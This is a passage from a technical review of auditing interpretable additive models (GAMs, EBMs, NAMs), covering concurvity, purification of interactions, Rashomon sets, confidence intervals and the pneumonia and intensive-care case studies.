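The correlation is between the contributions of two inputs across the records, not between the inputs themselves. The average lies between 0 and 1, and λ here sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for lower correlation. Siems and colleagues prove that perfect concurvity is impossible among curves whose contributions are all uncorrelated. Each curve's contributions form a vector with one entry per record. Zero correlation puts these vectors at right angles, and non-zero vectors at right angles cannot cancel out.

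The clearest measurement of how much the penalty reduces accuracy comes from California Housing, a dataset of 20,640 small districts where the task is to predict the median house price. The penalty reduced the average correlation from about 0.2 to 0.05, while validation error rose from 0.59 to 0.66. Siems and colleagues then trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it, from different random starting weights. The average test error was about 0.64 with the penalty and 0.58 without it. Prices in this dataset are usually in units of $100,000, so the typical error grew by roughly $6,000, or 10%. Siems and colleagues describe the penalty as reducing concurvity without significantly compromising prediction quality, but a bank or insurer might well consider this increase in error significant.

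The loss of accuracy from the penalty depends on the data. In Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the contributions were nearly uncorrelated even without the penalty, so it was less needed. On synthetic data with seven closely related inputs, the penalty reduced the average correlation from 0.22 to 0.03, while the share of variation the model explained fell only from 80.8% to 79.3%.

In return, the penalty made the curves easier to read. Without it, the California curves for the number of households and for population largely cancelled each other out, so each effect appeared large even though together they hardly changed the predictions. With the penalty, both effects were small. The importance of most inputs also varied less from one training run to the next.

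Zhang and colleagues object that the regulariser selects an answer without showing that it is right. When two inputs are identical, it pushes the model to use only one of them, but it can be either one. Siems and colleagues' own experiments confirm this. When x1 = x2, the models relied on one input or the other, depending on the starting weights. When the correlation was 0.9, they more often used x1, the input that determined the outcome.

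Accuracy is little help in making such a choice, as an experiment on synthetic data with seven inputs illustrates. The outcome depends directly on x1, x5 and x6, but x5 is almost exactly the square of x3. Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on the three correct inputs and got an average error of 0.528. When they replaced x5 with x3, the error was 0.539, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between runs. The regularised models in Siems and colleagues' experiment ranked the three correct inputs highest, but nobody could have confirmed that these were the correct ones without knowing how the data were generated.

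Zhang and colleagues also note that uncorrelated contributions can still depend on each other non-linearly. They trained NAMs on two strongly correlated inputs whose effects partly overlapped. As they strengthened the penalty, the correlation between the contributions fell, but one remained a curved function of the other, so a reader still could not separate the two inputs' effects. They suggest penalizing any form of dependence, not only linear correlation.

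The main danger for an auditor is misreading a flat curve. If a regularised lending model has a flat curve for race, the model does not use race directly, but the same effect may be present in the curve for neighbourhood. A different starting point for the fit might have put it in the curve for race. No penalty can determine which curve the effect belongs in without records in which the two inputs differ, or outside knowledge about which input should matter. Until one of these is available, the organisation can flag cases like x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, whose combination of values is unlike anything in the training data.

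### Interactions that hide single-input effects

Centring stops constants from moving between an EBM's terms, but it does not make the terms unique, because an interaction term can contain an entire single-input curve. Adding any function of x1 that averages zero to the curve for x1, and subtracting it from the interaction between x1 and x2, changes the plots but leaves every prediction the same and both terms centred. Hsiao and colleagues present centring as enough to make the terms unique, while Krúpová and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it outside their study.

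A very small example shows how far the plots can diverge. Let a function equal 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. All four versions in this table compute it:

| Version | Constant | Each input's own effect at 0 / at 1 | Interaction, both 0 | Interaction, exactly one is 1 | Interaction, both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Large single effects | 0 | 0 / +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
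| Purified, independent inputs | 0.25 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Purified, inputs agree 80% of the time | 0.4 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

Neither input appears to have any effect of its own in the interaction-only version, but each appears to add a full point in the version with large single effects. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) use similar examples in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* to show that one model can support contradictory interpretations.

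They solve this by defining an interaction as whatever the single-input curves cannot express. They make this precise with the functional ANOVA, a standard way of splitting a function into a constant, single-input effects and interactions. Each single-input curve must average zero, and so must every row and column of an interaction table, weighted by how often each combination occurs. Only one set of terms meets these conditions, as long as the data distribution is not degenerate.

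Suppose first that the inputs are independent and each is 1 half the time, so that each of the four combinations has a weight of 25%. The constant is the function's mean, 0.25. The function averages 0.5 when x1 is 1 and 0 when x1 is 0, so the effect of x1 is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. The same holds for x2. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the constant and both single effects. If both inputs are 1, it is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. If only one is 1, the single effects cancel, leaving 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

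Now suppose that the inputs agree 80% of the time, with both 0 in 40% of cases and both 1 in 40%. The mean rises to 0.4. Simple averaging no longer works for the single effects. Cases with x1 = 1 average 0.8, which is 0.4 above the mean, but part of that difference arises because most of them also have x2 = 1. Lengerich and colleagues use a version of the functional ANOVA that the statistician Giles Hooker published in 2007 for dependent inputs, which solves for all the terms jointly. By symmetry, each input has an effect of m at 1 and −m at 0. Let a be the interaction when the inputs agree and b the interaction when they differ. Then:

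- both 1: 0.4 + 2m + a = 1
- both 0: 0.4 − 2m + a = 0
- exactly one is 1: 0.4 + b = 0

The solution is m = 0.25, a = 0.1 and b = −0.4. Each row of the interaction table averages to zero, as required, because 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.

The function and the single-input effects are the same as before, but the interaction's share of the function's total variance falls from a third to a sixth. An auditor who ranked the terms by importance would therefore place this interaction lower in the second population, although the model's prediction for any given individual is the same in both.

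### How purification works in practice

Purification converts an existing model to this form. It subtracts the average of each row of an interaction table from that row and adds it to the matching point on the single-input curve. It then does the same for the columns. Correcting the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so it repeats both steps until all the averages are zero. Finally, it moves the averages of the single-input curves into the constant. These steps do not change the model's predictions.

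With independent inputs, one pass over the rows and columns is enough. If the inputs agree 80% of the time and the procedure starts from the interaction-only version, the first pass gives x1 an effect of ±0.4 and x2 an effect of ±0.16. Later passes bring both to ±0.25. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the procedure converges, and in their tests on random tables, almost all of the movement happened in the first pass.

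Purification was tested on several real datasets. For the records of Florida defendants, the test used a general-purpose boosted-tree model that could use two inputs per tree but had no rule for fitting single-input effects first. Before purification, many of its single-input effects had the opposite sign from those of ordinary GAMs. Afterward, they agreed much better. On California Housing, the unpurified heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive land in the Pacific Ocean. This error came from the high prices around Los Angeles and San Francisco, and purification removed it.

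EBMs are less prone to the problem because they fit the single-input curves first. In a GA2M of deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age, but it noticeably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a marker of kidney function, because that input took part in many interactions. *DNAMite* (2024) presents a GAM for survival times. It goes further by freezing the single-input curves before training the pairs, and treats this as a way to avoid purification. Given the result for blood urea nitrogen, an auditor should still check that the rows and columns of each pair's table average zero.

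Spline models usually prevent the overlap in advance. Wood describes centring the basis functions for each input before multiplying them to form an interaction, so that the product cannot contain a single-input effect. In his model of diabetic eye disease, the penalty then reduced two of the three possible interactions to zero. Centring also gives a unique answer, though not always the one purification gives. For the both-inputs function, it gives interaction cells of ±0.25 however often the inputs agree, provided each input is 1 half the time. A spline model and a purified EBM could therefore compute the same function but display different interactions.

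Purification requires a choice of weights. Lengerich and colleagues compared the observed frequencies, equal weights for all combinations of input values, and a mixture of the two. On the Florida records, the choice noticeably changed the strength of the single-input effects. They think the weights should come from the true distribution of the data, but that has to be estimated. Equal weights count combinations that never occur, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of credit history, as much as common ones. An auditor comparing models from two hospitals should purify both with the same weights. Otherwise, a difference between the curves may only reflect a difference between the patients.

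Ordinary regression has the same problem when it includes a product of two inputs. In the score x1 + x2 + x1x2, the coefficient of x1 is 1. If the analyst measures the second input from a different zero point, as z = x2 + 1, the same score becomes z − 1 + x1z, and the coefficient of x1 is 0. The original coefficient was the effect of x1 for someone with x2 = 0, a value that may be unusual or even impossible.

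### What is fact and what is convention in a plotted curve

In a GAM without interactions, the difference between two heights on the same curve stays the same wherever the developer places the zero line. The height above zero, and therefore the sign of a contribution, is a convention that depends on the data used for centring. Under concurvity, the differences still describe the model, but they are weak evidence about the world because another model could make the same predictions on every record with differently shaped curves.

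Once a model includes interactions, a difference along a single-input curve is no longer a fact on its own, because part of the effect may be in a heat map. The total change in score is still a fact if the auditor fixes the other inputs, changes one and adds up every term that involves it. The strength of an interaction also has a version that no convention can alter. For a function F of two inputs, it is

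F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

This contrast equals 1 for all four versions of the function of both inputs. Di Cecco uses the same contrast, between one input and all the others together, to measure interactions in neural networks. He proves that a model is additive exactly when the contrast is zero for every input and every choice of values. An auditor can compute the contrast from the model's outputs without a plot.

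The contrast depends on the scale of F. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the product x1x2 contains an interaction, while its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, contains none. Similarly, a GAM that is additive in log-odds is not additive in probability.

These conventions can affect what a company tells an applicant. Suppose a lender's default-risk score includes the both-inputs function, and the lender ranks its reasons for a refusal by the size of each input's own contribution. For an applicant whose inputs are both 1, each of these contributions is zero in the interaction-only version and +0.25 after purification. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give this applicant different reasons, unless both first purify their models with the same weights.

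## Checking whether the data settle the shape of a curve

Centring and purification give a model a single agreed set of plots, but another model fitted to the same records might be just as accurate and have differently shaped curves. An auditor can check for this in four ways, roughly in order of effort: refitting the model with other algorithms, refitting it on resampled data, counting the cases behind each part of a curve, and computing how far the curve can move before the fit gets noticeably worse.

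### Refitting with other algorithms

Chang and colleagues trained nine kinds of additive model on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. The datasets ranged from 457 to 284,807 records, and each model was trained five times on different splits. Six of the nine were serious contenders:

- The standard EBM takes the inputs in turn.
- EBM-BF, for "best first", works at each step on whichever input reduces the error most.
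- XGB builds its curves from single-split trees, using the boosting library XGBoost.
- XGB-L2 does the same but allows each tree only one input, so that more inputs get used.
- The spline model fits smooth curves.
- FLAM, the fused LASSO additive model, penalises every difference in height between neighbouring values, which favours flat stretches with few jumps.

The other three were logistic regression and two crude variants of it.

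Averaged over the ten datasets, the six contenders had AUCs between 0.862 and 0.866. On the COMPAS records, which cover 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, their AUCs ranged from 0.742 to 0.745, while each model's AUC varied by about 0.015 from one split to another. The differences in accuracy were therefore too small to favor any of them. Yet among these six, race had no effect in EBM-BF but a strong one in the spline model. Length of stay made no difference in FLAM but raised the predicted risk steeply in the spline model. Chang and colleagues cite that spline curve as an example of overconfident extrapolation where there are few records.

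Two additive models can disagree where data are plentiful even if both have finished converging. Di Cecco points out that concurvity can leave the individual curves undetermined, and the models' fitting algorithms can also penalise different shapes. Di Cecco's suggested rule, that such a disagreement means at least one fitting procedure has not finished converging, is therefore too simple for an audit.

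### A flat curve for race

Chang and colleagues compared the losses of the standard EBM and EBM-BF for each racial group. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to what happened. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693.

| Defendants | Number | EBM | EBM-BF | EBM without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,172 | 0.586 | 0.589 | 0.587 |
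| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.579 |

EBM-BF has a nearly flat curve for race because of how it chooses inputs. It fits the strongest inputs first, and race has a modest effect compared with them. If those inputs are correlated with race, their curves account for much of its signal, and little is left for the race curve to fit. The standard EBM updates the race curve in every round, before the other inputs' curves have accounted for all the shared signal.

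Groups can receive different average scores even when the curve for race is flat. Suppose 70% of group A and 30% of group B have an earlier conviction, and the model adds 0.5 to the score for having one. Earlier convictions then add an average of 0.35 to scores in group A and 0.15 in group B, a gap of 0.20 that does not appear in the curve for race. Part of this gap may reflect a real effect of earlier convictions, and part may arise because the model uses them as a proxy for race. Neither curve shows how large each part is.

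Deleting race from the standard EBM had a similar result. The overall loss rose by only 0.1%, and it hardly changed for Black or white defendants. An auditor who looked only at these figures might conclude that race had never affected the model's predictions, although it had a clear effect before it was deleted. For Asian defendants, the loss rose by 6.1%, nearly as much as the 6.5% difference between EBM and EBM-BF. Presumably the remaining inputs could make up for the missing race curve in the large groups but not in such a small one.

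However, the evidence of harm to Asian defendants is weak. An average difference of 0.030 across 31 people adds up to 0.93. A single defendant could account for nearly all of that if the model's probability for the actual outcome fell from 50% to 20%. Among the 11 Native American defendants, EBM-BF did better than the standard EBM.

The Adult census data provide somewhat better evidence, because the small groups there have a few hundred members. Deleting race raised the loss by 0.15% overall, but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the Indian/Eskimo category and 1.0% for the 271 people in the "other" category. EBM-BF is less informative on this dataset because its loss was about 5% higher even for white people.

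Chang and colleagues conclude that a model that spreads its effects over many inputs is better for revealing possible bias, although they do not claim that its race curve is causally correct. Their EBM took the inputs strictly in turn, but current EBMs mix in greedy steps by default. An auditor looking for bias should therefore also fit a version with greedy_ratio set to 0 and compare the curves for sensitive inputs. Comparing the average predicted risk with the actual rate in each group is also useful, because the result does not depend on which input the model assigns an effect to.

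### Jumps that algorithms miss or invent

The choice of algorithm also affects medical models. MIMIC-II is a dataset of 24,508 intensive-care patients, about 12% of whom died. In an EBM trained on it by Chang and colleagues, the risk of death generally rises with systolic blood pressure but dips near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to treatment thresholds, since patients just above these values probably receive more aggressive care. The spline model and FLAM missed all three dips.

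A simulation by the same team makes this apparent support for trees less certain. They kept the real patients' inputs but generated new outcomes from a known additive model, so they knew the true curves. Each algorithm did best when the true curves came from a model of its own kind. When the true blood-pressure curve was a smooth spline, the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. These are two of the three places where the EBM had appeared to detect treatment thresholds in the real data. The thresholds may well be genuine, but an auditor would need treatment records to confirm them.

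Chang and colleagues also scored how well each algorithm recovered the true curves, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. They repeated this with five kinds of true model and kept each algorithm's lowest score. These lowest scores, averaged over six datasets, were 54 for FLAM, 52 for XGB, 38 for the standard EBM, 35 for the spline model and 23 for EBM-BF.

They nevertheless recommend tree-based GAMs, with EBMs narrowly first. Their summary adds up each algorithm's ranks on six properties, giving the EBM 12.5 and XGB 13, where lower is better. One property is the use of many inputs, which the EBM's design favours. Without it, XGB would lead with 9 to the EBM's 11.5. The ranking is a reasonable guide to which algorithms to try, but it does not justify trusting an EBM's curve without a second fit.

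### Resampling and counting cases

Refitting the same algorithm on different samples of the records shows how much a curve depends on whose records were used. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures this for CALM, a model that can give an input several curves and chooses between them using a small tree of other inputs. The paper tested 376 inputs with five refits, each on 80% of the records. All five refits matched on whether to use more than one curve for 77% of the inputs, and on the whole tree for 71%. For the other 23%, a developer who trained the model only once could have reached a different conclusion about whether the input interacts with others, depending on the sample.

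Resampling cannot reveal an error that the algorithm makes on every sample. For example, a spline model will smooth over a sharp jump each time, so its curves will look stable even though they all miss the jump.

Counting the cases in each bin is quicker and catches a different problem, which is a curve that covers a range with no data. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, describe an EBM for pneumonia deaths that adds 0.22 to the risk score of anyone with a heart rate between 38 and 125. That range is normal, so the added risk makes no medical sense. No patient in the dataset had a recorded heart rate in that range. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, mostly because it was normal, and the missing values had been coded as zero. The model had connected the raised risks on either side of the gap. Chen and colleagues expect most other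 algorithms to do the same, so comparing algorithms would not have exposed the error.

For bins that are not empty, a rough formula shows how precisely the data fix the height of the curve. With the other curves held fixed, the standard error in log-odds is about

1 / √(n p (1 − p))

where n is the number of cases in the bin and p is their risk. At a risk of 10%, a bin with 1,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.11, and a bin with 10 cases has one of about 1.1. Most of the curves in a typical medical GAM span less than that.

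### The range of near-optimal curves

Refits produce only a few of the models that fit well. The full collection, called the Rashomon set, contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a stated margin of the best model's error. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001, taking the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys methods for exploring such sets. A computer can list every member for small decision trees, but not for GAMs, because the heights of their curves vary continuously. *Understanding and Exploring the Whole Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (Zhong et al., 2023) instead approximates the region that contains the good models for sparse GAMs, whose curves have only a few steps.

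Their method starts by fixing where the steps are, so that a list of step heights, written ω, describes the whole model. Let ω* be the list with the lowest loss, L*. Close to this minimum, the loss is approximately

L(ω) ≈ L* + ½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises in each direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at the minimum is zero. If the margin is ε, the Rashomon set is approximately all ω for which

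½ (ω − ω*)ᵀ H (ω − ω*) ≤ ε

This inequality describes an ellipsoid centred on the best model. Its long axes are combinations of heights that can change a lot with little effect on fit. Concurvity and bins with few cases both produce such axes. Because the true loss is not exactly quadratic, Zhong and colleagues then adjust the ellipsoid to match the real set more closely. They also derive ellipsoids for models with fewer steps by merging neighbouring steps.

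Once the ellipsoid is available, a computer can quickly draw thousands of good models from it, or search it for extremes. An auditor can then report an input's importance, meaning the average size of its contribution across the data, as a range instead of a single figure. If the whole range is well above zero, every good model in the ellipsoid relies on that input; if the range includes zero, at least one good model does without it. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that the range for race in the Florida data starts at or near zero and extends some way above it. An auditor should not read too much into a low value, though, because 31 people have almost no weight in an average over 6,172.

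*CASHomon Sets* (2026) extends the idea to several types of model and their settings at once. In its regression example with 30 data points, varying the settings of one algorithm produced models that covered only part of the near-optimal set. A good model with a different curve may therefore exist even if a few refits agree.

### Is the drop near 330 real?

Two of these papers appear to disagree about the curve relating the PFratio to the risk of death in the MIMIC-II data. The PFratio measures how well a patient's lungs transfer oxygen to the blood. Low values mean poor lung function, so the risk should fall steadily as the ratio rises.

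Chang and colleagues found that the risk predicted by their EBM and by FLAM drops sharply at 332 and then rises again. Doctors often do not measure the ratio in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had replaced the missing values with the average, 332. The drop therefore reflects the low risk of the unmeasured patients. The spline model could not represent this drop, which distorted its curve between about 300 and 600.

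Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 models from their approximate Rashomon set for the same data. The curve jumped down near 330 in 7,012 of them but not in the other 2,988, some of which had an upward jump instead. This variation seems to show that the data leave the drop in doubt, although Zhong and colleagues also attribute the jump to mean imputation (filling in missing values with the average), which should leave very little doubt about it.

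The number of patients involved helps explain this. Zhong and colleagues give the bin a weight of 0.00012, or about three of the 24,508 patients. Chen and colleagues, who also used MIMIC-II, report that 60% of patients had no measured ratio, which would put about 14,700 patients at the filled-in value. The table compares the two bins, assuming the dataset's average death rate of 12.25% in both and holding all other heights fixed. The ellipsoid formula implies that moving a single bin's height by δ raises the average loss by about ½ w p(1 − p) δ², where w is the bin's share of patients.

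| | Bin with the filled-in values | Bin near 330 in Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 60% | 0.012% |
| Number of patients | about 14,700 | about 3 |
| 95% margin for the height | ±0.05 | ±3.5 |
| Rise in average loss if the height moves by 1 | 0.032 | 0.000006 |

These cannot be the same bin. The most likely explanation is that the three-patient bin lies right beside the crowded one. A jump is the difference between the heights of two neighbouring bins, so it is only as certain as the less certain height. The three-patient bin can move up or down with almost no effect on a model's fit, which would make the jump at its edge change direction from model to model even if the crowded bin stayed low in all of them. The published figures do not prove this, partly because the papers seem to have used slightly different versions of the data; Chen and colleagues give the average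 as 323.6, not 332.

An auditor should not read the 7,012 models as a 70% chance that the drop is real, because that proportion depends on how the researchers sampled the ellipsoid and how wide a margin they allowed. The auditor would learn more by asking for the number of patients on each side of the jump and the height of the crowded bin in each sampled model.

A drop in risk at 332 would be dangerous even if it appeared in every good model. It would correctly describe the records, in which most patients with that value were healthy people whose ratio was filled in because nobody had measured it. But a new patient with a measured ratio of 332 may have damaged lungs, and the model would predict a low risk for that patient too. The test data contain the same filled-in values, so the error hardly affects measured accuracy.

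Redrawing the curve by hand would not solve the problem either, because the two groups fall at the same point on it but need different risk estimates. Chen and colleagues recommend giving missing values their own code, such as −1, and refitting the model. In their supplement, *Interpretable Missing Values in Healthcare*, they also plot separate curves for patients with measured ratios and those with filled-in ratios, and the patients with filled-in ratios have a much lower risk.

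They also offer an automatic check for this kind of fault, which measures how sharply each curve bends at every bin, marks the most extreme 5% or so as outliers, and raises a warning if the bin containing the input's average is among them. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous inputs in MIMIC-II. Two more sophisticated ways of filling in the ratio, which predict the missing value from the patient's other data, did not help because they gave many healthy patients low ratios. This reduced the predicted risk for sick patients across a wide range, from 0 to 800.

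### Confidence intervals for EBM curves

EBM plots usually come with error bars that show how much the curve varied between refits on different samples. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the software makes 16 refits by default and holds out 15% of the records each time. The bars are at best a rough guide to the curve's uncertainty. If each refit uses a random 85% of the same records, any two refits share most of their data and will tend to agree. For a simple average, the spread between such samples is only about 0.42 times the true standard error. The bars also don't reflect errors shared by all the refits, such as a peak that every refit flattens.

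Spline models have had a theory of confidence intervals for decades. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, provide one for a modified EBM. Their version takes a moving average of the trees instead of adding them up, so that with enough rounds the model settles on a limit that they can describe mathematically. In that limit, the height of a curve at any point is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. They prove that, as the number of records grows, the error in this height approaches a normal distribution. For the variant they recommend when inputs are related, this gives a 95% interval of

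height ± 1.96 × σ × ‖r(x)‖

Here σ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise in the outcomes, and ‖r(x)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Halving the interval's width takes about eight times as many records. The interval applies to one point at a time, so the true curve has more than a 5% chance of leaving the band somewhere along its length.

In simulations with 1,000 records and 5 to 20 inputs, the new intervals contained the target 94.5% to 95.1% of the time. Intervals from refitting an ordinary EBM on 250 bootstrap samples (random draws with replacement) contained it 29% to 51% of the time. With five inputs, the new method took 3 seconds and the bootstrap took 26.

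The comparison probably exaggerates how bad the bootstrap bands are. The ordinary EBM's error rose only from 0.514 to 0.583 as the number of inputs grew from 5 to 20, which suggests that Fang and colleagues measured error, and probably coverage as well, against noisy outcomes. A bootstrap band describes uncertainty in the fitted score and is not meant to contain individual outcomes. The new method also had a larger error in every setting, reaching 1.004 with 20 inputs, and its intervals were five to seven times as wide. These results are for the model's whole prediction. For individual curves, Fang and colleagues report good coverage on a simulated example with four inputs.

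The proof also does not cover most of the models discussed here. It assumes a continuous outcome with constant noise, but death, default and reoffending are yes-or-no outcomes. It also requires that the true curves have limited slopes and that no combination of input values be extremely rare or extremely common. The PFratio data break both of these requirements, because the risk drops abruptly at a value most patients share. For the recommended variant, the proof further requires that the trees for different inputs not group the records in nearly the same way, which rules out severe concurvity. Fang and colleagues say the proof could be extended to yes-or-no outcomes. Until someone does this, an auditor of a credit or mortality model can use bootstrap bands to find the least stable parts of a curve but should not treat them as 95% intervals.

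*EviNAM* (2026) addresses the same problem for neural additive models by estimating both the noise in the outcomes and the model's own uncertainty without refitting. Critics of the underlying technique argue that it has difficulty measuring the model's own uncertainty, which is the part an auditor needs to judge a curve.

### Uncertainty about a curve and uncertainty about the model

Even a perfect confidence interval would not have resolved the disagreement over race in the Florida data. An interval indicates how much a curve would change if someone repeated the same procedure on new data. EBM-BF could have a narrow band around zero while the spline model had a narrow band around a strong effect. A Rashomon set addresses the uncertainty that arises when different models fit the existing data almost equally well.

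As records accumulate, a confidence band shrinks towards a single curve, but a Rashomon set with a fixed margin does not, because it always includes models slightly worse than the best one. The margin is a judgement, so an auditor should ask how large it was and why. On the Florida records, the AUCs of the best algorithms differed by 0.003 and varied by 0.015 between splits, so a margin tight enough to exclude one of them would have been hard to justify.

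Developers also widen or narrow the choice of curves through ordinary settings. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 EBMs to predict demand for rental bikes from five inputs. They varied which inputs to leave out, how many interactions to include, how many bins each curve could have and which curves could only rise or only fall. The models were comparably accurate, but their plots looked quite different. In an experiment with 108 users, an algorithm adapted the model to some of them, and these users ended up with a variety of models.

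This flexibility does little harm when a model predicts bike rentals. In lending, a company could choose among many equally accurate models the one with the least awkward curve for a sensitive input, and still show the auditor only plots that accurately represent that model. An auditor should therefore ask how many versions the developer fitted and who chose between them, and should see the curves for sensitive inputs from the rejected versions.

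Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts a set of good models instead of one, since experts may know which input plausibly causes the outcome. They accept that one stable model may be enough when the aim is only to automate a decision predictably. That exception has limited use in medicine, credit and criminal justice, where people also read the curves as evidence about what raises a person's risk.

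## Reading the curves and correcting the model

A curve can be unsafe to act on even when the data determine it well. In a medical model, it may reflect the biology of a disease, the treatment that earlier patients received or the way staff filled in the records. Any of these can help predict recorded deaths, but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know how ill people would become without its care. Caruana and colleagues made the best-known attempt to tell these patterns apart, using a model of pneumonia patients.

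### The pneumonia records and the rejected network

The data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died. Each patient has 46 inputs from the medical history, a physical examination, laboratory tests and a chest X-ray. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same database in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, using measurements from the first 48 hours of each stay. They report that it covers inpatients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988. The records therefore exclude anyone a doctor sent home instead of admitting, although the original project was meant to identify patients who did not need a hospital bed.

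Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352:

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost, a boosting method | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The test set had only about 470 deaths, so such small differences are weak evidence for ranking the models, but they do suggest that the additive models lost little or no accuracy here. *GAM CHANGER* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) found much the same on these records, with an AUC of 0.853 for a GAM and 0.850 for XGBoost. Most of the GA2M's lead over logistic regression came from the detail in its curves. Medical experts had cut each continuous input into ranges for the logistic regression, such as 40 to 54 for age, and the GA2M's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used the same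 ranges.

The neural network that the original project rejected had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) reports that the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule linking asthma to a lower risk of death. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real, partly because of intensive care and partly because asthmatics tend to notice breathing trouble early and reach a hospital sooner.

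The researchers rejected the network because they worried about what else it had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, in which case the network would recommend sending them home.

This worry later gained some support when the GA2M associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, two patterns the original project had missed. Caruana believes the old network had learned such patterns too. That is likely, but he infers it from the data, not from the network itself.

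### Biology, treatment or record-keeping

The table gives the most likely origin of the patterns in six of the model's curves.

| Input | Pattern in the curve | Most likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | Lower risk | Treatment |
| Chronic lung disease | Lower risk | Probably treatment |
| History of chest pain | Lower risk | Probably treatment |
| Age | Flat to 50, steep rise from 66 to 90 | Biology |
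| | Small jumps at 67 and 86 | Unclear |
| | Drop after 100 | Probably chance, as there are few patients |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Low risk at 0 | Recording: nobody measured it |
| | Low risk below 30, high risk from 50 to 200 | Biology |
| Heart rate | High risk at 10–30 and 125–200 | Biology |
| | No patients in the normal range | Recording: staff entered normal rates as 0 |

In the 2025 re-analysis, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, which would reduce an average-risk patient's probability of death from 10.9% to 8.9%. Chronic lung disease lowered the odds by 18%, and a history of chest pain lowered them by more than 30%. These effects hardly depended on the algorithm, so they are unlikely to be artifacts of how the model was fitted.

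The treatment explanation rests mainly on the doctors' account. Another possibility is that doctors admitted asthmatics with milder pneumonia than other patients, so the asthmatics in an inpatient database would be less ill on average. In either case, the low risk results from how doctors handled asthmatics, and using it as a reason to send them home would be dangerous.

Lengerich and colleagues found better evidence of treatment effects in MIMIC-IV, a newer set of intensive-care records that includes treatments. The risk of death should rise steadily with creatinine, a marker of kidney trouble, but in these records it was highest at 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply at higher levels. Use of continuous dialysis rose abruptly at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. This supports the idea that good treatment can make the sickest patients look safe, although it doesn't prove that the same thing happened to asthmatics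 in 1988.

The shape of the urea nitrogen curve has several causes. Healthy values are about 10 to 20, and values above 30 can mean kidney damage, heart failure or internal bleeding, so the rise makes biological sense. In the re-analysis, the risk climbs quickly between 30 and 40 and then stays flat until 80. Lengerich and colleagues suspect this is because doctors began treating patients at a round number. Most patients have a recorded value of 0 because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well. If a hospital starts testing everyone, its healthy patients will have their real values recorded instead of 0, and the model will score them using a part of the curve fitted to patients whom doctors had a reason to test.

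Heart rate has a similar but more extreme problem, because it is coded as 0 for 91% of patients. If a hospital enters a real rate of 80, the prediction will come from a part of the curve where there is no training data.

A reader can easily explain too much of the age curve. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 could reflect retirement, with its changes in activity and health insurance. For the jump at 86, they suggest that doctors may treat the very old differently, or that the model may be wrong. They recommend refitting on another sample to see whether the second jump persists. The drop after 100 could be due to chance or to the unusual genes of people who live that long. Wang, Kale and colleagues found the same drop in a random forest and in XGBoost, where it was harder to see. All these models learned from the same few patients that old, so finding the drop in several of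 them does not establish its cause.

### Can anyone audit 4,456 terms?

The second model in the 2015 study predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs, including test results, drugs and earlier visits, and was trained on 195,901 patients. The finished GA2M had 4,456 terms. Its AUC of 0.783 matched LogitBoost's and exceeded logistic regression's 0.752.

Caruana and colleagues sorted the model's terms by their contribution to each patient's risk and showed the top six for each of three patients, instead of trying to review the whole model. One patient with a 93% risk had been an inpatient 19 times in the past year, and the four largest contributions came from counts of inpatient visits. Another, also at 93%, had received several cancer drugs, and the top six terms indicated aggressive chemotherapy.

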